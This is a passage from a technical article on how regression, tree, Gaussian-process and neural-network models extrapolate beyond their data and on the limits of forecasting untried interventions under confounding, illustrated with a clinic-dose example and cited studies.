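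The choice of variable hardly matters for another plot on the diagonal, but it matters a great deal for the untried combination of 50 kilograms of fertilizer and 10 millimetres of water. Ignoring shrinkage, the model that kept fertilizer forecasts a yield of 200, while the true yield is 40. It also forecasts no benefit from extra water, the only change that would raise the yield.

Faletto and Bien proved a version of this in *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022). In their setting, an unobserved variable affects the outcome, and the data contain two equally good proxies for it, each equal to the hidden variable plus a little noise. As the penalty falls from a high value, the lasso tends to select one of the proxies, with equal chances for each, and then another useful input before the second proxy. Either proxy works well for forecasting similar cases, but the lasso's choice is a poor basis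 for action if changing only one of them would affect the outcome.

Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) note in *A Stable Lasso* that when an irrelevant input is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to tell them apart, however much data there is and however strong the penalty. Their method first ranks the inputs, taking the correlations into account, and then penalises the highest-ranked ones less, so it depends on the ranking being right.

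Ordinary least squares keeps both columns, and its variance formula can help identify unreliable forecasts. *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) gives an example with 13 records and strongly correlated inputs. The estimated variance of the forecast was 0.46 at a point in the middle of the region where the method is expected to forecast accurately. It was 5.3 at a point outside the convex hull that still followed the usual pattern among the inputs, and 1,689 at a point that broke the pattern. Once the lasso has dropped one of two matching columns, a variance calculated from the remaining column alone no longer shows that a point breaks the pattern. Even if the lasso keeps the right column, that column's coefficient equals the effect of changing the lever only if there is no confounding.

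### Linear models against flexible ones

*Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, preprint 2022, journal article 2023) compared linear models with forests and neural networks on real data outside the support, using nine scientific datasets. Six concerned materials and molecules, with outcomes such as melting temperature and the strength of concrete. The other three concerned the weight of fish, the noise of airfoils and the number of rings in abalone shells.

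For the extrapolation test, an algorithm grouped similar rows into 3 to 10 clusters, and the researchers assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing. For the interpolation test, they split the rows at random. They made ten splits of each kind for every dataset.

The linear model had a single input, constructed separately for each split. A program raised the original inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied two to five of the results together. It did this 500,000 times and kept the product that correlated best with the outcome in the validation rows. The researchers compared this model with a random forest and a small neural network, both of which used all the original inputs and default settings. They divided each model's typical error by the standard deviation of the test outcomes, so a model that always forecast the test average would score 1.

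| Test | Median error, linear | Median error, forest and network | Splits won by the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

The linear model's error was about twice that of the flexible models in interpolation but only 5% higher in extrapolation. The gap narrowed mainly because the flexible models got much worse. In extrapolation, the linear model's error was 0.81 and the flexible models' error was 0.77, and neither kind was much better than forecasting the average.

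The comparison also favours the linear model in some ways. Its input was often a curved function of the original measurements, such as the square of a fish's length multiplied by other terms. The program chose that input using outcomes from validation clusters, which were not given to the forest or the network. Tuning might have improved the flexible models, although Muckley and colleagues used default settings because tuning for interpolation can harm extrapolation. The linear model almost always did best on fish weight and heat capacity, the two datasets where the constructed input was most closely related to the outcome. This suggests that a good input mattered more than fitting a straight line.

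Lin and colleagues offer a possible reason why flexible models lose their lead. Suppose a flexible model learns a line plus a curved component. In a new setting, the line still holds, but the curved component shrinks to a fraction a of its former size. The linear model leaves this component out, so its extra squared error is proportional to a². The flexible model includes it at full size, so its extra error is proportional to (1 − a)². The linear model is therefore more accurate whenever a is below one half. The proof assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, so it applies more directly to a new hospital than to a dose nobody has tried. It also assumes that the linear part is stable. If the trend changed between settings, a linear model would be just as wrong.

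Newer comparisons have mixed results. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned mathematics problems into tables by varying the numbers in each problem and calculating the exact answers. For each of 100 tables from school-level problems, models trained on 102 rows and forecast the 26 rows with the largest answers, nearly all of which were higher than any in the training data. In the table below, an R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than forecasting the average of the test rows.

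| Model | Answers exactly right after rounding | Median R² |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| TabPFN v2.5 (pretrained) | 7.8% | 0.76 |

The straight line did better than the trees but was still poor on a typical table. Adding curved terms helped a lot, although the variance table for the clinic would suggest the opposite. These tables contain no noise for the extra terms to amplify, and many of the answers come from multiplying quantities together, which a degree-2 polynomial can reproduce exactly. Holding out the largest answers is also the hardest possible test for a forest, because its forecasts have an upper limit.

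In materials science, linear models do not reliably outperform neural networks. *Known Unknowns* (2025) reports errors on out-of-distribution materials for 11 properties. Its linear baseline, ridge regression, shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. Ridge had a larger error than the neural network CrabNet on all 11, but a smaller error than another network, MODNet, on six.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, show that the choice of inputs can greatly affect how well a model extrapolates. They forecast the formation energy of alloys, a measure of stability, after training on a 2018 database in which no value exceeded 1.575 electronvolts per atom. The test alloys, added by 2021, had values up to 4.416. Above the training range, a neural network trained from start to finish on this task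 had a typical error of 2.78. A simple regression method using standard chemical descriptors did little better, at 2.26. The same method's error fell to 0.88 when its inputs came from networks already pretrained on a large collection of atomic structures.

Over the whole test set, the simple method had an error of 0.70 on standard descriptors, compared with 0.54 for XGBoost on descriptors of the same kind. With the pretrained inputs, the simple method's error was 0.30. Ridge regression on those inputs was slightly less accurate, but still much more accurate than the network trained end to end.

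In a separate test of the approach on layered compounds, the researchers held out whole families of host material from training. The errors were unusually large for graphite-based compounds. Although carbon was common in the training data, graphite was the only electrically neutral host in the dataset, and the trends learned from ionic hosts did not apply to it.

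## What other models assume beyond their data

Flat forecasts and straight lines are only two of the ways a model can extrapolate. Statisticians have added slopes to trees and tried to infer the shape of the curve from the scatter of the data. Neural networks extrapolate in other ways. Each method still returns a number for dose 15, so each has a default way of forecasting beyond its data.

### Trees with a slope

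The simplest fix is to fit a line in each leaf instead of storing a mean. The last leaf of the clinic's hand-built tree holds doses 9 and 10, with outcomes 18 and 20, and the line through them gives 30 at dose 15. Beyond the data, the tree now continues the slope of its last leaf, which can differ from the average slope. If the clinic had tried doses up to 20 and the effect had levelled off at 10, the line in the last leaf would be flat, while a line fitted to all twenty doses would keep rising.

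These forecasts are noisy because very few records determine the slope. The line through doses 9 and 10 forecasts six times the outcome at dose 10 minus five times the outcome at dose 9. If each outcome has noise with variance σ², the forecast has a variance of 36σ² + 25σ² = 61σ², compared with 1.19σ² for the line through all ten records. Numata and Tanaka, whose trees have linear leaves, normally take the median of the trees' forecasts instead of the mean, so that a few extreme lines have little effect. They tested the method on the water solubility of 1,290 compounds. In each of ten random splits, an anomaly detector marked 65 to 85 test compounds as lying outside the training data. Linear leaves did not significantly improve accuracy overall, although the forecast for one compound improved notably.

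Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018), in *Local Linear Forests*, keep the forest's weights but use them to fit a line. With one input, their method finds the μ and θ that minimise:

Σᵢ wᵢ(x₀)(Yᵢ − μ − (Xᵢ − x₀)θ)² + λθ²

Here x₀ is the new case, wᵢ(x₀) is the forest's weight for record i, μ is the forecast, θ is the local slope, and λ is a penalty that shrinks the slope. For dose 15, the hand-built tree puts half the weight on dose 9 and half on dose 10, so θ = 0.5/(0.25 + λ) and μ = 19 + 5.5θ. With no penalty, the forecast is 30. A penalty of 0.25 halves the slope and gives 24.5, and a very large penalty gives 19, the same as the plain tree.

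Friedberg and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, which uses only rows inside the data. That suits their purpose of fitting smooth trends better inside the data and near its edges, where a case's neighbours are mostly on one side. They also fit a ridge regression to the rows in each cell before splitting it, and split on the residuals, so that the trees don't use up splits on a trend that the final line will capture.

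### A lasso first, then a forest

Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, wanted to forecast corn yields in the 99 counties of Iowa. Yields have risen for decades as seed and farming methods improved, so the next harvest may well exceed every earlier one, and some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. For 2015, a random forest's typical error was slightly more than 10% higher than that of linear regression. Their remedy has five steps:

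1. If there is reason to, add new columns to the table, such as squares or products of the inputs.
2. Fit a lasso and calculate its residuals.
3. Train a random forest to forecast those residuals from the original inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other lasso penalties and forest settings, and keep the combination whose total forecast does best in cross-validation.
5. For a new case, add the forest's forecast of the residual to the lasso's forecast.

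The clinic's lasso with a penalty of 3.3 forecasts 26.2 for dose 15, and its residuals at doses 9 and 10 are 1.4 and 1.8. If the hand-built tree replaces the forest, its last leaf adds the mean of those two residuals, 1.6, and the total forecast is 27.8.

| Lasso penalty | Lasso at dose 15 | Tree's addition | Total at dose 15 | Total at dose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| 3.3 | 26.2 | 1.6 | 27.8 | 19.8 |
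| 8.25 | 20.5 | 4 | 24.5 | 19.5 |
| 16.5 or more | 11 | 8 | 19 | 19 |

At dose 10, the penalty hardly matters, because the tree adds back most of what the lasso's shrinkage removed. At dose 15, the tree adds the same amount as at dose 10, so the combined predictions range from 19 to 30 depending on the penalty. Cross-validation measures only the small differences within the range of the data, so it can easily select a penalty that is too large for extrapolation. In tests on concrete strength, the selected penalty averaged 1.0 for the combined method and 0.08 for the lasso alone.

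In simulations, the combined method beat a plain forest in all six set-ups, and by a wide margin in the three where one input was mostly higher in the test data than in the training data. In those three, the outcome changed linearly with that input when the others were held fixed, so it was correct to extend a linear trend. The combined method also beat the forest on the concrete data, including when the researchers trained on mixes with less than twice as much cement as water and tested on the rest.

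### Forecasting the change instead of the level

A tree model can also forecast levels outside the range of its training data if it is trained to predict changes. Suppose a shop's weekly sales have risen by 10 every week, from 100 to 300. A forest trained to forecast sales from the week number gives about 300 for every future week. A forest trained on the weekly change forecasts a rise of 10 each week, so the shop's forecast is 310 for next week and 320 for the week after. Each forecast change can be no larger than the largest past change, but the changes can add up without limit.

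A tree that forecasts the change in sales still forecasts the same change for every price cut larger than those tried. Suppose the shop has tried price cuts of 1, 2 and 3 dollars, which raised weekly sales by 20, 40 and 60. If sales are now 300, a tree with one price cut per leaf forecasts 360 for a cut of 3 dollars, which is more than the shop has ever sold. It also forecasts 360 for a cut of 6 dollars.

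*Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (März and Rasul, 2024) uses boosted trees to set the coefficients of a time-series model. In the simplest version, next week's sales are θ times this week's, and the trees calculate θ from features such as store type, holidays and sales campaigns. Forecasts can then exceed every past sales level. But trees with constant leaves still give the same θ for the largest campaign in the data and for one twice its size.

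The form of the time-series model is a further assumption. If sales have just reached 200, adding 10 each week and multiplying by a θ of 1.05 both give 210 next week, but after 20 weeks the first gives 400 and the second 531. März and Rasul also describe an older approach, in which the analyst removes the trend and seasonal pattern, fits trees to the remainder and then adds the parts together. This approach is less suitable for series without a clear trend or seasonal pattern.

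### Reading the curve from the scatter

The methods described so far use the average outcome near the edge of the data. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) also uses the scatter around that average. Most regression models assume that Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η shifts the outcome after the function g is applied to the input. Engression assumes that Y = g(X + η), so the noise shifts the input before g is applied.

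Suppose the clinic's patients absorb up to 3 units more or less than the dose on the label. Some patients given dose 10 then absorb 13, so their outcomes reflect the drug's effect at 13, a dose the clinic has never prescribed. If the trend continues, outcomes at dose 10 range from 14 to 26. If the effect almost stops rising at 10, they range from 14 to just over 20, with about half bunched near the top. The median is 20 in both cases, so a model of the median alone can't distinguish them, but a model of the whole distribution can.

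Engression fits the whole distribution by training a neural network that takes an input and a random number and returns a simulated outcome. The training loss is the average distance between simulated and real outcomes, minus half the average distance between two simulated outcomes for the same input. The first term pulls the simulations towards the data, and the second rewards spread, which prevents the network from returning the median every time.

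Shen and Meinshausen prove that, if g always rises or always falls and the noise is symmetric, the method recovers the median as far past the edge of the training data as the noise reaches. In the example, that is dose 13. In simulations, the training inputs went up to 2 and the noise reached about 2 further. Repeated fits nearly matched up to an input of 4 and diverged after that. More noise extended the reliable range.

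All of this depends on whether the noise enters before or after g. Outcomes bunched near 20 could also come from an instrument that can't measure much above 20, in which case they would provide no information about higher doses. If the noise comes after g, the method may fall back to a straight line. Shen and Meinshausen prove this for a simple case in which the true curve is quadratic and the data contain only two input values.

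They also ran 590 tests on real data from fields such as climate science and public health. In each test, the methods were trained to forecast one variable from another on the lower or upper part of the input's range, then tested on the rest. The table shows how often each method's squared error was far above that of the best method in the same test. The figures for the two neural methods, engression and the ordinary network, are averages over 18 settings.

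| Method | More than 30% above the best | More than double the best |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | 14% | 2% |
| Linear regression | 34% | 11% |
| Ordinary neural network | 60% | 21% |
| Quantile regression forest | 62% | 28% |

The tests used nearly every pair of variables in both directions, so that each variable forecast the other. Unless a relation is linear, engression's assumption must fail in at least one direction, so the results suggest that the method can still work when the assumption is somewhat wrong. Linear regression often came second. Shen and Meinshausen suggest that this may be because real relations tend to be close to linear beyond the training range.

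Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, look for a scale on which the relation becomes simple at the edge of the data. If Y is the square of a positive X and there is no noise, the top 1% of inputs produce the top 1% of outcomes. In terms of ranks, the relation is therefore a straight line, even though the original curve is steep. The method works in four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of each variable, using a formula from the statistics of extreme events for the tails.
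2. Convert both variables to a common scale on which they have the same distribution.
3. Fit a line there, using a forest's weights to favour nearby records.
4. Convert the line's forecasts back to the original scale.

Beyond the last record, the forest's weights stop changing, so its predictions follow a single straight line on the common scale. Converted back to the original units, that line can bend upwards or downwards, depending on the tails of the input and the outcome. The theory requires inputs and outcomes with no upper limit, and noise whose extremes are not so large that they hide the signal. Rainfall may meet these conditions. A clinic's doses stop at 10 because somebody chose that limit, so they have no natural tail to extend. This makes progression a doubtful choice for many novel actions.

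Buriticá and Engelke ran simulations comparing engression and progression with two kinds of forest on a square-root, a quadratic and a cubic curve, using 1,000 training points for each. Beyond the training data, the ordinary forest's predictions stayed flat. A local linear forest continued in a straight line, which was clearly better on all three curves but still fell short on the quadratic and the cubic. Engression and progression both followed the curvature, but engression rose too slowly on the cubic and progression rose too fast on the quadratic.

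In a test with two inputs, one with a square-root effect and the other with a cubic effect, the ordinary forest had the largest errors under every shift in the inputs and progression had the smallest. In a harder test with five inputs, two of which interacted, engression and progression again did better than the forests overall, but the local linear forest had a fairly low error when the shift was in an input with a strong linear effect.

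### Handing over to a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and assumes that outcomes at nearby inputs are correlated. It gives each forecast an uncertainty, which grows as the correlation with the training data fades. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* puts one in every leaf of a single tree. If d is a case's distance from the centre of the leaf's data, adjusted for how widely the data spread in each direction, the forecast is:

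(1 − w) × leaf mean + w × Gaussian process forecast, where w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − τ)/T))

The weight w is near 0 at distances well below the threshold τ and near 1 well above it, and T sets how gradually w changes.

With the usual kernels (the formulas for how correlation fades with distance), a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data. If that mean is a constant, the forecast is flat again, now with a wide interval that stops widening once the correlation is gone. Adding a linear term to the kernel makes the forecast continue a slope instead, with uncertainty that keeps growing. Numata and Tanaka show a similar return to a constant in support vector regression. Its forecast is a constant plus bell-shaped bumps centred on training points, and the bumps vanish far from those points.

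The paper's extrapolation test used an outcome that was a linear function of three inputs, plus noise. The tree learned from inputs between 0 and 1 and forecast outcomes for inputs between 1.3 and 2. It had much lower error than the same kind of tree with constant leaves, and its reported uncertainty rose with distance from the training data. It also beat the constant-leaf tree on 14 of 20 standard datasets, but there the researchers used error on the test rows to choose between kernels with and without the linear term. Nobody can choose that way for an untried action, because it has no outcomes to check against.

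### Neural networks: a line or a constant

A ReLU network, the most common basic design, is built from units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with zero. With one input, the forecast is a chain of straight pieces that bends wherever a unit switches on or off, and it is straight beyond the last bend. Such a network can still match either of the formulas that fit the clinic's records, the steady rise or the plateau:

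- 2 × max(0, dose)
- 2 × max(0, dose) − 2 × max(0, dose − 10)

The second has one more bend, at dose 10, so it forecasts 20 for dose 15 instead of 30.

The design therefore guarantees a straight line eventually, but the training determines where the line starts and its slope. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. They proved that for very wide networks with two layers, the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the distance. When they tested other depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the forecasts outside the training data had an R² above 0.99, and the forecasts became straight almost immediately.

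The network's slope can differ from ray to ray, and it can be wrong even when the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that a network learns a linear relation everywhere if it has enough training data covering every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training, like the café's delivery column, or when some inputs had only one sign. Linear regression needs less variety in its data because it can only fit a linear relation.

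How a network extrapolates depends on the kind of unit it uses. Units that use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve, level off at both ends. Networks of these units extrapolated well when the true function was also a hyperbolic tangent and the training range was wide enough, but not for other functions. With units that square their input, a two-layer network could extend a quadratic curve, but a four-layer network could not, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

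*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a neural network's forecasts often approach a constant as inputs move further from the training distribution. This constant is close to the best forecast the network could make without seeing the input. For a network that minimises squared error, that best forecast is the mean training outcome, which is 11 for the clinic. A forest's forecast also becomes constant, but at 19, the level at the nearest edge of the training data. A network that returned to the mean would forecast a lower outcome for a huge dose than for dose 10.

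The two findings are compatible, since a constant is a line with a slope of zero, and they may also describe different ways of being far from the data. Xu and colleagues scale the input up along a ray, so any unit that stays switched on contributes more and more. An unfamiliar kind of input, such as a photograph of something new, can have numbers no larger than those in the training data. If it switches on few of the units that respond to familiar patterns, the output stays close to the network's constant terms. This is an inference from how the units work, but it suggests that a network is more likely to continue the trend at dose 15 and to predict something near the average for a patient unlike any in the records.

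Separately trained networks can also give different forecasts beyond their training data. On air-quality data, Shen and Meinshausen trained networks with three to nine layers on the lowest quarter of one pollutant's values, ten times for each depth. The forecasts agreed inside that range and diverged beyond it, more so for deeper networks. Each forecast may still be nearly straight, with a slope that depends on the random starting weights. Shen and Meinshausen suggest measuring uncertainty by this ensemble disagreement, the spread between forecasts of separately trained models. It can be more informative than the spread across a forest's trees, which stays constant beyond the last threshold.

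The default of a pretrained tabular model such as TabPFN is harder to state, because it depends on the artificial tables used in pretraining. Suppose the trend continued in 70% of the artificial tables resembling the clinic's and levelled off at once in the other 30%. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly and minimised squared error would forecast 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27 for dose 15, although the actual result would be either 30 or 20. TabPFN v2.5 evidently continues some trends, since it did far better than the tree ensembles in the *TabularMath* test, but that result may not hold for noisy records of what people did.

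### Choosing a default

Each of these repairs replaces the forest's assumption that the outcome stays constant beyond the data with another assumption, and the records alone can't show which one holds. The clinic could partly test these assumptions by training each model on doses 1 to 7 and forecasting the recorded results for doses 8 to 10. A straight line would be exactly right there, and a forest would be too low. But a drug that levels off at dose 10 would give the same result, so the test shows only that the trend continued from dose 7 to dose 10.

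Knowledge of how the system works can justify a choice. For the concrete data, Zhang and colleagues added the ratio of cement to water as an input because strength is roughly proportional to it under an engineering rule. Xu and colleagues studied networks that find the shortest route through a graph, a calculation that repeatedly adds distances and takes the smallest total. When they built the nonlinear step, taking the smallest total, into the network, it could forecast well for graphs larger than any in training. A pharmacologist who knows that the clinic's drug works by binding to a limited number of receptors has a reason to expect a plateau, though ten outcomes on a straight line don't show how high the plateau will be.

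## What past data can say about an untried intervention

So far, the clinic's patients have all been alike, so the only doubt about dose 15 was whether the trend would continue. In real records, people usually had reasons for what they did. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, and shops cut prices when business is slow. A forecast can then fail even for an action that people have taken hundreds of times, because the association in the records differs from the action's effect. Solving this problem does not solve extrapolation, or vice versa.

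### Observing a dose and setting a dose

*Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) begins with the model Y = γX + ε, where ε is noise. As a statistical model, the equation describes only how X and Y vary together. To conclude from a positive γ that raising X would raise Y, we must also assume that some physical process produces Y from X and stays the same when somebody changes X from outside.

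Researchers distinguish the two questions using notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A regression estimates E(Y | X = x), the average outcome among cases where X happened to be x. Anyone choosing a dose needs E(Y | do(X = x)), the average outcome if somebody set X to x in every case.

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists three standard conditions under which the two are equal among cases with the same recorded circumstances. For the clinic, they are:

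- Consistency: the outcome of a patient who got dose 8 is the one that setting dose 8 would have produced.
- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded circumstances, the dose a patient got is unrelated to how that patient would respond to any given dose.
- Positivity: patients in those circumstances had some chance of getting the dose.

Confounding violates exchangeability, and an action outside the support violates positivity.

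### When sicker patients get higher doses

Suppose the drug always helps, but sicker patients do worse:

outcome = 2 × dose − 3 × severity

Severity runs from 1 to 10, and the doctors always prescribed a dose equal to the severity but did not record the severity. The outcome in the records is therefore 2 × dose − 3 × dose, or −dose. It falls by one unit for each extra unit of the drug, even though each unit of the drug raises the outcome by two.

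A doctor is considering a dose other than the usual one for a patient of severity 5. The table compares the actual outcomes with forecasts from a straight line and from a tree built by the same rules as the earlier hand-built one.

| Dose set for a patient of severity 5 | Actual outcome | Line's forecast | Tree's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −4.5 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | −7 |
| 15 | 15 | −15 | −9.5 |

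Dose 8 is inside the training range, and the clinic has prescribed it many times, but only to patients of severity 8. Both models forecast that it would make this patient worse, but it would help. At dose 15, the linear model's forecast is wrong by 30. All of that error comes from confounding, since the drug's effect is linear. The tree's error is smaller only because its forecast stops falling.

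The line still predicts correctly for patients whom doctors treat in the usual way. An insurer who knows only that a doctor prescribed dose 8 should expect an outcome of −8. But the slope reflects both the drug and the doctors' habits. If doctors had set the dose at twice the severity, the recorded outcome would have risen by half a unit per unit of dose, even with the same drug.

*CaMeWM* (2026), which presents a model for planning tumour treatment, includes a proposition that unmeasured confounding generally prevents researchers from identifying a treatment's effect, even when the data contain both treatment levels. Adding more patients to the data would not solve this problem.

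Recording the severity would not be enough either. The dose and severity columns are identical, so 2 × dose − 3 × severity and −1 × dose both fit the records perfectly. The confounding problem would then be a support problem, because the records contain no case of dose 8 at severity 5, like the farmer's untried mix of water and fertilizer. If the doctors had sometimes departed from their rule, a regression on both columns could recover the 2 and the −3.

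A randomised trial removes the confounding. If the clinic assigned doses 1 to 10 by lottery, the average severity would be 5.5 at every dose, and the average outcome would be 2 × dose − 16.5. The slope would be correct, but the clinic would still have no patients on doses above 10.

| | Forecast for doses 1 to 10 | Forecast for dose 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses assigned by lottery | The data are enough | Needs an assumption about higher doses |
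| Doses followed unrecorded severity | Needs a way to remove the confounding | Needs both |

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem in the same way. The first assumption is that the data determine the causal function, which gives the effect of setting X, everywhere on the support. The second is that any two candidate functions that agree on the support agree everywhere. For a broad class of interventions, the first assumption is enough if the new actions stay inside the support, and the two together are enough if they don't.

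Their own method, NILE, has a separate component for each problem. It handles confounding with an instrumental variable, which affects the dose but is unrelated to the hidden severity and affects the outcome only through the dose. An example might be the pack size that a pharmacy happened to have in stock. NILE uses the instrument to estimate a smooth curve within the training range, then extends the curve beyond that range as a straight line. The straight line is an assumption, as it was for the linear models described earlier.

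### Why the records cannot settle the question

Return to the patients who are all alike, whose records fit both a steady rise and a plateau. Those are only two of the possibilities. The following formula fits the same records perfectly for any value of k:

outcome = 2 × dose + k × max(0, dose − 10)

A forecast of 30 for dose 15 is right when k is 0, but the outcome is 130 when k is 20 and −70 when k is −20. Whatever we forecast, we can choose a k that makes the error as large as we like.

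Christiansen and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose we know only that the causal function is continuous, and the new actions cover some region outside the support. Then for any forecasting function and any number c, some mechanism would have produced the same data but put the function's worst-case squared error at least c above the best achievable. This is true even if the data determine the effect of every action inside the support.

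To learn what an untried action would do, someone must either try it or, as *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) notes, assume a structure that links untried actions to tried ones. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) points out that observational data alone cannot verify such an assumption.

As in King and Zeng's result, a limit on the slope makes the possible error finite. Christiansen and colleagues' bound on the excess squared error is 4δ²K², where K is the slope limit and δ is the distance from the support. For dose 15 and a slope limit of 2, the bound again allows an error of up to 20. But the slope limit is also an assumption about untried doses.

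Experiments on one lever at a time may leave a combination of levers undetermined. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) gives an example that we can turn into a story about a café. The café opens late whenever there is a festival in town, and on half of those late evenings, chosen at random, it also offers a discount. Its records don't mention the festivals. Two possible mechanisms are:

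- The café sells out if there is a festival, it opens late, it offers a discount and it has some luck.
- The café sells out if there is a festival, it offers a discount and it has some luck. Late opening makes no difference.

Every discount in the ordinary records came with late opening, so both mechanisms predict the same results. Their predictions also match if the owner experiments with late opening alone or with discounts alone. When the owner imposes a discount, the café still opens late during festivals, and on other days it does not sell out under either mechanism.

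Suppose the owner now closes early every day and always offers a discount. If festivals and luck occur independently, each half the time, the café never sells out under the first mechanism and sells out on a quarter of days under the second. Both mechanisms would produce the same records and the same results in both experiments.

For almost all causal models, observational data do not fully determine the effects of interventions, according to a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues cited in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026).

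### Reaching a new dose through a hidden variable

An assumption about the steps between action and outcome can sometimes make up for the missing doses. In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023) present a method for a task they call Rep4Ex. They assume that the action has a linear effect on some hidden variables, which in turn affect the outcome through a curve of unknown shape. For the clinic, the hidden variable might be the activity of a hormone, measured relative to its normal level:

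activity = m × dose + V

outcome = ℓ(activity) + U

V is the patient's natural variation in activity, ℓ is the unknown curve, and U is everything else that affects the outcome. V and U can be related. For example, patients with naturally high activity may also be older. But the dose must be independent of both, as in a randomised trial.

If the clinic can measure the activity, it can forecast the outcome of dose 15 in four steps:

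1. Regress activity on dose to estimate m. Suppose it is 1.
2. Subtract m × dose from each patient's activity to get V. A patient with a dose of 9 and an activity of 12 has a V of 3.
3. Fit the outcomes as one curve in activity plus another curve in V. The curve in V absorbs the confounding between activity and outcome, so the curve in activity is an estimate of ℓ, apart from its height. The average recorded outcome fixes the height.
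4. Calculate the activity that dose 15 would produce in each patient, which is 15 + V, and look up the outcome on the curve. The patient with a V of 3 would reach an activity of 18. The forecast is the average of these outcomes over all patients.

The clinic has never prescribed dose 15, but it has seen an activity of 18, for instance in patients on dose 10 whose V was 8. A regression of the outcome on the dose alone doesn't use this information, and Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that it can't identify the effect of an untried dose. Engression also depends on variation that enters before the curve.

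The method can only use levels of activity that some patients have already had. If V never exceeded 8, the highest activity in the records would be 18, and dose 11 would push some patients to 19. The theory therefore requires V to have no upper or lower limit. Even then, extreme values are rare in a finite dataset. If V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, about 2% of patients on dose 10 have an activity above 20, but about 16% would at dose 15, so the forecast would depend heavily on a few unusual patients.

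Often nobody can measure the hidden variable. Suppose the clinic has only blood readings that depend on the activity in an unknown, nonlinear way. For this case, Saengkyongam and colleagues train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into a few numbers and reconstructs the readings from those numbers. They add a penalty that pushes the average of the numbers towards a linear function of the dose. They prove that, under their conditions, if this average is linear in the dose and the numbers lose no information, the numbers match the hidden variables up to a linear transformation and a shift. The four steps work equally well on this transformed scale.

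The conditions are strict. There must be at least as many levers as hidden variables, and the readings must determine the hidden variables without noise. The actions must also vary continuously over some range, which rules out the clinic's ten whole-number doses.

The evidence for the method comes from simulations. One used 10,000 cases and a wavy outcome curve. An ordinary network trained to forecast the outcome from the action failed beyond the training range. The new method did better as the training range widened, and was almost exact when the training actions ran from −1.2 to 1.2. In tests with 2, 4 and 10 levers, the researchers trained on values between −1 and 1 and tested on values between −3 and −1. The method had a much lower error than the ordinary network and did about as well as a version that used the true hidden variables. All the simulated actions had linear effects on the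 hidden variables, so these tests don't show how often real actions have linear effects.

*Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) extends engression's guarantee to causal effects. Under the same kind of assumption about the noise, its method can recover the median outcome of setting a treatment to a level outside the observed range.

### Assumptions that make new combinations predictable

With several levers, it helps to know that some of them do not interact directly. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, give an example with three switches. Suppose they control a machine, and switches 1 and 3 never act jointly on the same part of it. The distribution of the machine's readings x then splits into two factors:

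p(x) ∝ f₁(x; switch 1, switch 2) × f₂(x; switch 2, switch 3)

Nobody has run the machine with all three switches on. If p₁₁₀ is the distribution with switches 1 and 2 on and switch 3 off, and so on, the missing distribution is:

p₁₁₁ ∝ p₁₁₀ × p₀₁₁ / p₀₁₀

Dividing p₁₁₀ by p₀₁₀ cancels f₂ and leaves the effect of turning on switch 1 while switch 2 is on. Multiplying by p₀₁₁ applies that effect to a machine with switches 2 and 3 on. For example, suppose the reading is an alarm that is either on or off. If the odds of an alarm are 1 with only switch 2 on, 2 with switches 1 and 2 on, and 3 with switches 2 and 3 on, then the odds with all three on are 2 × 3 / 1 = 6, a probability of about 86%.

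In this example, the training data cover the six settings in which switches 1 and 3 are not both on. If these two switches interact, the forecast will be wrong, and nothing in the six datasets would reveal it.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested their approach on simulators based on two biological systems. Models that assumed a chain of causes without loops did best on simulators with that structure. The factor models did better on simulators built from factors, though some did well on both kinds. The researchers also trained XGBoost to forecast the outcome from the switches alone. It did surprisingly well on a simulated gene network, where it was almost indistinguishable from linear regression, but was less reliable on a cell-signalling system, where the effects of the switches were further from additive.

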